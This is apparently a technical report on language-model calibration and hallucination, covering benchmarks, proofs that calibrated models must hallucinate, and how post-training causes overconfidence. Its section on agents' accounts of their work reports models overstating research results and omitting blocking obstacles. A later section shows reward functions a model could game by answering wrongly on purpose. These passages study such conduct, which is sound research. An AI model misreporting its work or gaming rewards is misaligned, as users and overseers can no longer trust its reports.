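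The early figures overstate the models' general overconfidence because the organisers chose questions that leading models had answered incorrectly. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 200 wrong. On a test of only those 200 questions, it would have 80% confidence and 0% accuracy, a calibration error of 80 percentage points. The distortion is smaller for a model that wasn't used to select the questions, but it remains if models tend to fail on the same ones. The exam did show that models often expressed high confidence in wrong answers, but users can't work out from its results how far to discount a model's confidence in an everyday answer.

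### AA-Omniscience

The most detailed public figures for the newest models concern whether they answer or decline. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, tests models on 3,000 hard factual questions in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. The firm removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than on the original version, and results from the two versions are not comparable.

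*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions that an automated system wrote from authoritative publications. The system discarded questions that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. The tested models have no access to search and are told to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, while "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

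If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of responses in these four classes, the two main measures are

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*), and

hallucination rate = *i*/(*i* + *p* + *a*).

The net score runs from −100 to 100. It subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so a model maximises its expected score by answering whenever it is more than 50% confident. The hallucination rate measures how often a model gave a wrong answer on the questions it did not get right.

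Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) give rates from October and November. With the lowest rates on the benchmark's own page, they are:

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
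| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| LFM3-1.7B | Not stated | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |

The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate at high effort is nearly three times its rate at medium effort, so a figure for the model is ambiguous without the effort setting.

Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the best net score, 67, and the best accuracy, 79%. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of questions answered wrongly, so the model answers about 12% wrongly. It partly answers or declines the remaining 9% or so. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't answer correctly, must therefore be roughly 12/21, or 57%. That is among the highest rates, while LFM3-1.7B, a much smaller model, has one of the lowest.

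Fable gave 79 right answers and 12 wrong ones per 100 questions. A user who gains 1 unit from a right answer and loses 9 from a wrong one would therefore lose 12 × 9 − 79 = 29 units per 100 questions by acting on all of its answers, but would lose nothing with a model that never answered. These questions are harder than most that people ask, so the loss in ordinary use would be smaller.

### Why the hallucination rate does not measure calibration

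Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Its hallucination rate, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers and declined questions combined, is 20/40, or 50%. A second model gets 30 right and 30 wrong, and declines 40. Its rate is 30/70, or 43%, which looks better even though it gives 50% more wrong answers. The first model is wrong on a quarter of the questions it answers, and the second on half. Their net scores, right answers minus wrong ones, are 40 and 0, which correctly ranks the first model higher.

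Learning more can even raise a model's hallucination rate. If the first model learns the answers to ten of the questions it used to decline, it gets 70 right, 20 wrong and declines 10. It gives as many wrong answers as before, but its hallucination rate rises from 50% to 67%. This may partly explain why some very knowledgeable models have such high rates.

The rate also leaves out the model's confidence, so it can't measure calibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has 90% confidence in its answers to 50 questions and 30% confidence in its answers to another 50. If it answers everything, it gets 60 right and 40 wrong, and its hallucination rate is 100%. If it answers only the first 50, it gets 45 right and 5 wrong, and its rate is 5/55, or 9%. Its calibration is perfect in both cases, and only the confidence it requires before answering has changed. The next section covers the incentives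 in training and testing that lead models to guess so readily.

A low rate is still useful to know about because it shows how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer, and a user who can't check answers may well prefer a model that declines often. But a model can reach 0% by declining every question, so reports should give its accuracy alongside the rate.

Other companies use the term "hallucination rate" for different measurements. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement gave the model a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies of the page that OpenAI changed the figure to 2% later that day. OpenAI described such changes as fixes to give its best estimate of the model's performance. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the same model's rate at 51% on the original version of AA-Omniscience. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% comes from version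 1.1 of that benchmark, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that the newer model guesses more.

### Forecasts of future events

Forecasting tests avoid some of the problems with factual tests. A model can't have memorised the outcome of an event that hasn't happened, and nobody can pick out the questions it will get wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which collects probabilities of future events from models and people and scores them once the outcomes are known, using a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty.

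In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better). The best models already outperformed the general public, and based on the trend at the time, the institute expected them to match superforecasters around the end of 2026. The comparison is a year old and models were improving steadily, so it is not a reliable measure of the current gap.

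The comparison also doesn't show that the models were worse calibrated than the superforecasters, because the Brier score reflects more than calibration. The whole difference of 0.02 could come from probabilities that were all 14 points too high, or from perfectly calibrated forecasts based on less knowledge.

### Agents' accounts of their own work

People increasingly use language models as agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment and then report what they did. The user may read only this report. Its most important claim, that the agent has done the task, is often implicit.

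The simplest way to test this claim is to ask an agent for the probability that its work will pass an independent check. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked coding agents for this estimate before, during and after each task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than those made after reviewing the finished work, though not always significantly. Agents were best calibrated when they were asked to look for bugs instead of whether the work was correct.

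Long tasks make it easy to be overconfident because small risks add up over the steps, as they do over the claims in a long answer. An agent with an independent 98% chance of getting each of 20 steps right has only a 67% chance of getting all of them right. This overconfidence is another example of the hard-easy effect, because a 22% success rate means the tasks were hard for those agents.

A model's written report can be overconfident even if it states no probabilities. Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, October 2026). After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. The test covered only two models and one research problem, so it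 can't establish how common such overstatement is. Overconfidence matters more in research reports than in trivia answers because a reader would have to repeat much of the work to find the error.

A report can also mislead by leaving something out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that these two models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, which suggests that the models could often report the obstacle but did not do so by default.

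An outside test found a similar result for one of the two models. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a set of software questions within a broader coding test, because it was more likely to omit key facts.

Calibration measures can easily miss an omission. Suppose a manager asks an agent to add up a year's sales from 12 monthly files, and one file is missing. The agent adds up the other 11 and reports the total without mentioning the missing file. It may be 99% confident in its arithmetic, and the arithmetic may be correct, so a tester who scored that claim would find nothing wrong. But the manager wrongly takes the figure to be the total for the year. To catch this, a tester has to know which obstacles the agent met and score the claim the user will rely on ("this is the total for the year") as well as the sentences the agent wrote.

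## Must a calibrated model state falsehoods?

A model with calibrated confidence does not have to state falsehoods, because it can decline to answer when its confidence is low. But calibration can also refer to the probabilities a model assigns to the texts it could write, and a model calibrated in that sense must state some falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for an idealised base model, which has only been pre-trained. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) extended the proof in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They also argued that the usual way of grading models encourages them to keep guessing after post-training.

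### Two senses of calibration

So far, calibration has meant that a model's confidence in its claims matches how often they are right. Kalai and Vempala instead compare what a model writes with the source of its training text. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the next document from the source makes the statement *y*, and *g*(*y*) the probability that the model generates it. The model has what they call generative calibration if, for every value of *z*,

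average of *p*(*y*) over all statements with *g*(*y*) = *z* is equal to *z*.

Suppose the source always gives a certain person's birthday correctly, but the model never saw it in training and picks each of the 365 dates with probability 1/365. The source gives the correct date with probability 1 and the others with probability 0, so its average probability across the dates is also 1/365. The model therefore has perfect generative calibration, although it states a false date 364 times out of 365. If it also reports a confidence of 1/365 in whichever date it picks, its confidence is perfectly calibrated too. The model could avoid stating false dates by declining to answer.

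Calibrated confidence and truthfulness can also occur without each other. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and reports 0% confidence has no calibration error, while a model that is always right and reports 0% confidence never hallucinates but has the largest possible calibration error. They therefore reject the calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam as a measure of hallucination.

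### Facts without a pattern

Kalai and Vempala's proof concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. Their example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. By contrast, a model that has learned the rules of arithmetic can tell that 17 is less than 252,395 without having seen that statement. Kalai and Vempala assume ideal conditions, in which every training document is true and contains at most one arbitrary fact, the world doesn't change, and the model writes without a prompt.

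Even a very large training set will usually lack some of the facts in its source. The missing mass is the probability that the next document from the source contains a fact that was not in the training data. A model with generative calibration must give roughly this much probability to statements it has not seen. Nothing in its training data distinguishes the true unseen statements from the false ones, and far more of them are false. Most possible statements about what Wilkins ate for lunch, for example, are false. The model therefore gives nearly all of the probability it assigns to unseen statements to falsehoods.

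Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates it as the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Suppose a corpus mentions Einstein's birthday five times, a singer's three times, and two other people's once each. Two of these ten mentions are of birthdays that appear only once, so there is about a 20% chance that the next mention will give a birthday new to the corpus.

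For *n* training documents, Kalai and Vempala prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × *F*/*H* − 7/√*n*.

Here *F* and *H* are the numbers of true and false statements of the relevant kind, and miscalibration measures how far the model departs from generative calibration. With a million documents, 20% of facts seen once, a million falsehoods for every fact and no miscalibration, the rate is at least 0.2 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 19%.

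### Judging whether a text is valid

Kalai and colleagues derive a more general bound by comparing two tasks, writing valid texts and recognising them. They divide a finite set of plausible texts into a set *V* of valid texts and a set *E* of errors, and write |*V*| and |*E*| for the number of texts in each. The training text comes from a distribution *p* that contains no errors. The trained model writes each text *x* with probability p̂(*x*), and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to the texts in *E*.

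One can also use the model as a judge. Half the time, a tester shows it a valid text drawn from *p*, and otherwise an error picked at random from *E*. The judge accepts a text if p̂(*x*) is greater than 1/|*E*| and rejects it if not. Let err_iiv be the share of texts it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ, where δ = |p̂(*T*) − *p*(*T*)|

and *T* is the set of all texts the judge accepts. In words, δ is the difference between how often the model writes such texts and how often they occur in the training source.

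The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. If the judge accepts an error, the tester shows that error with probability 1/(2|*E*|), but the model writes it with probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice as high. These mistakes therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The judge's other mistake is to reject valid texts. If it rejects a share *r* of the training source, which contains only valid texts, this adds *r*/2 to err_iiv. The model gives rejected texts a total probability of at least *r* − δ. Valid texts account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of this, because there are at most |*V*| of them and each rejected text has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest is the probability of errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

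For the person whose birthday is not in the training data, *V* contains one date and *E* contains 364. The model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which the tester shows half the time, so err_iiv is 0.5. The judge accepts nothing, so δ is 0. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

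The same bound also covers errors not caused by missing facts. A trigram model, an old kind of language model, predicts each word from only the previous two. Given "She (or He) lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of" to predict the next word, so it cannot distinguish the two cases and is wrong at least half the time when choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". An earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), gives a more recent example. Asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably in part because it processes tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and counted one D.

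### Why pre-training makes δ small

Suppose the texts in *T* make up 40% of the training source, but the model writes them only 30% of the time, so δ is 0.1. Now multiply the model's probability for every text in *T* by a factor *s*, and rescale all the probabilities so that they still add up to 1. At *s* = 1, the slope of the pre-training loss with respect to *s* is

p̂(*T*) − *p*(*T*) = 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1.

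Raising *s* slightly therefore lowers the loss. The size of the slope is exactly δ, so a model with δ above zero has not yet reached a minimum of its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues use the same idea to explain why base models' answers are calibrated. The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment and has been trained for long enough.

A small δ is a much weaker requirement than a small expected calibration error, because δ compares the model with its source at only one threshold. Even the model that picks birthdays at random has a small δ.

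### Birthdays that appear once

Kalai and colleagues apply the bound to questions with arbitrary answers, such as birthdays. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of the *N* training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|*E*_c| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where |*E*_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions has. Suppose there are 100 million training examples about birthdays, and 20% of them are the only example about that person. There are 364 wrong dates for each person, and δ is 0. Then

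err ≥ 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 = 0.18.

The model must give a false birthday at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues leave out the corrections when they say that a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays in such a case. The last correction is larger when *N* is smaller, so with only a million examples, the guaranteed minimum would be about 8%.

The bound cannot be much higher than this. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a calibrated model that memorises every answer in its training data. On other questions, it outputs "I don't know" as often as the source does, and otherwise picks an answer at random. In this example, it would be wrong at most 20.1% of the time.

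The singleton rate helps explain which facts models get wrong. The capitals of most countries appear many times in the training data, and models rarely make mistakes about them. The titles of books and articles also appear in many places, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models may represent such facts poorly even when the data contain them. The same may be true of the invented court cases described earlier, at least where a model could have cited a well-known case instead. If so, the bound does not explain the best-documented harm from hallucination.

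*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested how hallucination depends on miscalibration and on the singleton rate, the share of facts seen only once in training. The strength of the relationship varied so much with the model and the data that the paper draws only qualitative conclusions. The singleton rate is therefore more useful for identifying risky kinds of fact than for predicting how often a particular model will be wrong.

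### Why a finished system can avoid falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, because post-training can reduce it, though it also reduces generative calibration. Suppose a model has learned 80% of the birthdays people ask about and says "I don't know" to the rest. It states no falsehoods, but it declines 20% of the questions, and the training source would have produced an answer to each of those, so δ is 0.2. Subtracting δ from a singleton rate of 0.2 leaves a bound of zero.

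For this reason, Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". They mean generative calibration. The model in the example can still report perfectly calibrated confidence if it reports 100% confidence in every birthday it gives. Developers therefore do not have to choose between truthful answers and calibrated confidence.

The earlier version of the paper describes a simple system that never hallucinates. It consists of a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and it outputs "I don't know" for everything else. A chatbot can likewise look up facts that were missing from its training data. But a search sometimes finds nothing, and searching does not prevent mistakes such as miscounting letters.

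To abstain on the right questions, a model must distinguish the facts it has learned from those it hasn't. The classifiers and sampling methods described earlier show that models have some of this information, though it is far from perfect. Learning more does not always make abstaining correctly easier. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a small model that has learned no Māori and can decline any question in the language, whereas a model that has learned some has to estimate its confidence.

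Giving up generative calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that, under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, any model that gives some probability to unseen statements very probably hallucinates, calibrated or not. For example, if at most 1,000 statements are true and a million statements are unseen, there is at least a 95% chance that at least 98% of the probability the model gives to unseen statements goes to false ones. The only sure way to avoid falsehoods in this setting is never to make a new statement. Real models can do better because they can infer some new facts from old ones, as in arithmetic, and because developers can correct them when they are wrong.

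### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

If abstaining prevents hallucination, developers could train models to abstain more often. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scoring discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, which is never less than the zero points for abstaining. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

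SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined to answer 2.6%. Its GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. If only right answers count, o4-mini scores higher, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −5.

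Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards, which they examined in June 2025, and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, rates replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" might get a 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors might get a 5 or 6. Some tests, including AA-Omniscience, do penalise errors.

It is less certain how much these scores affect the models people use. Developers rely on benchmarks to choose training data and methods, so they have an incentive to reject a technique that makes a model more truthful but less accurate. This effect is plausible, but the researchers did not train models under different scoring rules to test whether the models would guess less. Gemini 4 Argon's low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience suggests that a developer can resist the incentive.

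### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose including the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. For example, a right answer might earn 1 point, a wrong one lose *L* points and "I don't know" score 0. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model's confidence is above the threshold *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*) derived earlier. A tester can create the same incentive by awarding *t* points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer.

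Under such rules, one model can score best at every penalty by answering exactly when its chance of being right is above *t*. The earlier version of the paper calls this behavioural calibration. Testers can check this form of calibrated confidence without asking the model to state its confidence as a number, by comparing how often its answers are right and wrong at different thresholds.

In February 2026, the researchers ran SimpleQA on four models to find out which scoring rules would favour a technique that reduces hallucination. The technique was a consistency check in which the model answered each question twice and judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer; otherwise, it abstained. When the question specified no penalty for errors, the model instead chose the better of its two answers, because abstaining would have been pointless.

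In this table, the first number in each cell is the average score for the model's ordinary answers, and the second is the score with the check:

| Model | Rule not stated, *L* = 0 | Rule not stated, *L* = 1 | Rule stated, *L* = 0 | Rule stated, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
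| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The score is accuracy when *L* = 0 and accuracy minus the share of wrong answers when *L* = 1, so subtracting the second score from the first gives that share. When the rule was not stated, the check cut Grok 4's wrong answers from 47% to 15% of the questions, but it also cut the right ones from 49% to 36%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check.

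When the question stated the rule, the check improved every score. The penalty explains part of this, because with *L* = 1 the check also helped when the rule was not stated. With *L* = 0, the check helped only when the rule was stated, which let the system stop abstaining. The gain was only one or two percentage points, and it came from choosing between two answers.

Stating the rule also changed the models' ordinary answers. With *L* = 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told to make its best guess. GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini, by 21.8% to 20.2%. It had seemed less accurate in the ordinary test because that test penalised it for declining to answer more often.

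The researchers also tried penalties of 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but all four models' ordinary answers scored below zero at both levels, so a model that never answered would have done better. These scores mean that more than 25% of attempted answers were wrong at a penalty of 3, and more than 10% at a penalty of 9, even though answering at a penalty of 9 was worthwhile only above 90% confidence. The models either overestimated their chances of being right or failed to apply the rule.

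### Objections to the argument

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question. A model that abstains when told that a wrong answer loses nine points might still guess when a patient asks about a dose. A company could set a confidence threshold in its chatbot's system prompt, but the right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Testers could instead hide the penalties and vary them with the situation, to measure whether the model adjusts to the stakes without being told them, but they would have to agree on how harmful each mistake is.

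Some answers also don't fit the categories of right, wrong or withheld. If someone asks for a birthday and the model can identify only the season, "sometime in autumn" is more useful than either a made-up date or "I don't know". The theorem counts a biography with one wrong date as an error, just like one that is entirely invented, so err can be high even if most of what a model writes is true. Some mistakes can't be seen from the text alone, such as a correct answer about mobile phones given to someone who meant landlines.

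The theorem's setting is also much simpler than real life. Kalai and Vempala argue that most of the simplifications make the bound too low, because real training data contain errors, people can state the same fact in many ways, and users ask questions unlike those in the data. But they concede that some features of the real world might reduce hallucination. For instance, many facts are partly predictable. If Alexa Wilkins has the same lunch every day, a model can learn the habit and correctly state what she ate on a day its training data don't mention.

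The theory is also hard to test on the models people use. Kalai and Vempala note that generative calibration may be infeasible to measure, because each fact can be expressed in so many ways, and companies rarely release their training data. Das and Srivastava therefore used very simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. As the share of new sentences rose, so did the share that people and language models judged not to be reviews. That fits the theory, but a sentence that doesn't read like a review is very different from a false claim about a drug or a court case.

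## Why does post-training cause overconfidence, and can it be corrected?

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave an early sign that post-training can worsen a model's calibration. The base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less so after post-training. GPT-4 is long out of date, but researchers have since repeated the comparison on models they could train themselves. The damage depends on the loss or reward used at each stage of post-training, which also suggests how to correct it.

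### Before and after post-training

Supervised fine-tuning on example replies, usually the first stage of post-training, seems to do little harm to calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base Mistral-7B model and a version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a third version that had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO makes the replies that people preferred more probable relative to the ones they rejected. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found a similar split on Qwen3-4B. Supervised fine-tuning cut the calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034, while DPO and reinforcement learning made confidence less reliable.

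Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning both use a proper scoring rule, the logarithmic score of the next token, as their loss, but preference training does not. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used for GPT-4, also takes its rewards from a second model that predicts people's preferences. Such models tend to give high scores to replies that express high confidence, regardless of their quality.

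The evidence on RLVR, which rewards answers that a program can check, is less simple. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model on questions about a set of documents. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on maths problems. Both teams compared stated confidence before and after training, on the kind of task the models had practised and on others. The first row of the table comes from Damani and colleagues and the rest from Lee and Lee:

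| Model and training task | Accuracy, same task | ECE, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, documents | 40% → 63% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 53% → 54% | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 41% → 57% | 0.54 → 0.40 | 44% → 48% | 0.49 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 56% → 67% | 0.42 → 0.32 | 51% → 47% | 0.34 → 0.48 |
| Llama-8B, maths | 33% → 59% | 0.63 → 0.35 | 46% → 40% | 0.44 → 0.53 |

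On the practised task, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell, but this does not mean the models became more cautious. In the first row, the model evidently came to state about 100% confidence in every answer, up from an average of at most 93%, and its ECE improved only because it got more answers right. A model that always states 100% confidence has an ECE equal to its error rate, and after training this model had an error rate of 37% and an ECE of 0.37. Its discrimination score was 0.50, the same as chance. On the other tasks, where accuracy rose little or fell, the ECE rose.

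Token probabilities show the same thing. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems. Across five test sets, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4% and ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. But ECE restricted to bins where confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362. (By the paper's formula, this figure could never exceed the overall ECE, so the researchers presumably averaged over the answers in those bins alone.) On one competition set, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

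The rise on unfamiliar tasks does not always occur. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on either maths or programming and tested it on the other. Accuracy improved in both cases, and the ECE of the stated confidence fell from 0.472 to 0.335 on maths and from 0.418 to 0.315 on programming. RLVR reliably leaves models overconfident, but whether it increases their overconfidence depends on the task and on how one measures confidence.

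### What a reward for right answers does

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) normally gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward is the same whether the model says it is 60% or 100% sure, so nothing in the training corrects overstated confidence.

The reward also changes the probabilities of the answers. Suppose a model has two candidate answers to some type of question, and the first is right 60% of the time and the second 40%. If the model gives each answer with its probability of being right, it earns an average reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, compared with 0.6 if it always gives the first. Training therefore favours always giving the first answer. Ten samples then agree and the token probabilities approach 1, although the answer is still wrong 40% of the time.

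Pre-training has the opposite effect in this example. Its loss is 0.67 if the model assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, but 1.85 if it assigns 0.99 and 0.01.

Ma and colleagues state the effect as a theorem that the best policy gives a single response a probability of 1 unless training also rewards variety. This is slightly too strong, because a model that divided its probability among several right responses would earn the same reward. But when the model can't tell which answer is right, training still pushes it to drop the less likely one.

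### Overconfidence from the training algorithm

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), one of the most common algorithms for RLVR, can cause overconfidence even when the reward is a proper scoring rule. For each question, GRPO samples a group of responses and computes

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

It then makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable.

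Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested GRPO on outcomes that are truly random. They simulated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own probability of "yes", and trained a minimal model to state that probability, using the logarithmic score as the reward. After GRPO training, the model stated 0.99, the highest value available, in every category where "yes" was more likely than not, and 0.01, the lowest, in every other category. Its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when they left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Accuracy was 75% in both cases, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

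They found the same with a real language model, Qwen3-4B, which learned to predict whether disturbing one gene in a cell would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity. The ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

For example, suppose the true probability is 0.7, and half of the answers in a group give 0.7 while the other half give 0.8. Under the logarithmic score, 0.8 scores 0.13 better than 0.7 if the outcome is "yes" and 0.41 worse if it is "no". On average, 0.8 scores worse, since 0.7 × 0.13 − 0.3 × 0.41 ≈ −0.03. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which rescales both gaps to the same size, so 0.8 has an advantage of +1 after a "yes" and −1 after a "no". Its average advantage is then 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and GRPO reinforces it. The same happens with 0.9 against 0.8, and so on up to the limit.

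### Adding confidence to the reward

Damani and colleagues' repair is to have the model state a confidence *q* with each answer, and to subtract a Brier score from the reward. If *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*z* − (*q* − *z*)².

An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns, on average,

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] + (1 − *p*)(−*q*²) = *p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²].

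The expression in square brackets on the right is the expected Brier score, which equals (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Substituting this gives

expected reward = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals the probability *p* that the answer is right. That maximum is *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model does best to give the answer most likely to be right. With *p* = 0.6, a model that states 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, and one that states 100% earns 0.20.

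The researchers tested this method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. They used 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text, and removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of them, so that the model often lacked the information it needed. The model trained with RLCR got 62.1% of such questions right, compared with 63.0% for the one trained with ordinary RLVR. Its ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.37, and its discrimination score was 0.69, compared with 0.50. On maths problems, accuracy was nearly the same (72.7% and 72.9%), and the ECE was 0.10, compared with 0.26.

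RLCR models also write an analysis of their uncertainty before they state a number, which might account for some of the gain, but most of the gain came from the reward. Asking the ordinary RLVR model for such an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, and RLCR without the analysis still had an ECE of 0.09, compared with 0.03 with it.

### Rewards that a model can game

Not every proper scoring rule can take the place of the Brier score. Suppose the reward is *z* plus the logarithmic score, so that a right answer earns 1 + ln *q* and a wrong one earns ln(1 − *q*). A model that deliberately answers wrongly and states a confidence of 0 earns ln 1 = 0. A model that gives its honest best guess earns

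*p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

on average, which is below zero until *p* reaches about 0.65. Doubling the weight of the Brier score creates a similar problem below *p* = 0.5. These are the average rewards for an honest best guess, and a deliberate mistake with zero confidence earns 0 in every column:

| Chance of being right | Correctness minus Brier | Correctness minus twice Brier | Correctness plus log score |
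|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards are safe from this. Let a right answer earn *f*(*q*) and a wrong one *g*(*q*). A model can't gain by answering wrongly on purpose if

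*f*′(*q*)/(*q* − 1) = *g*′(*q*)/*q* ≤ 0 for every *q*, and *f*(0) ≥ *g*(0).

The condition on the slopes makes honest confidence optimal. The condition at zero means that, when confidence is zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. If the Brier score has weight *k*, then *f*(0) = 1 − *k* and *g*(0) = 0, so the condition at zero holds only if *k* is at most 1. With the logarithmic score, this condition fails because *f* falls without limit as *q* approaches 0.

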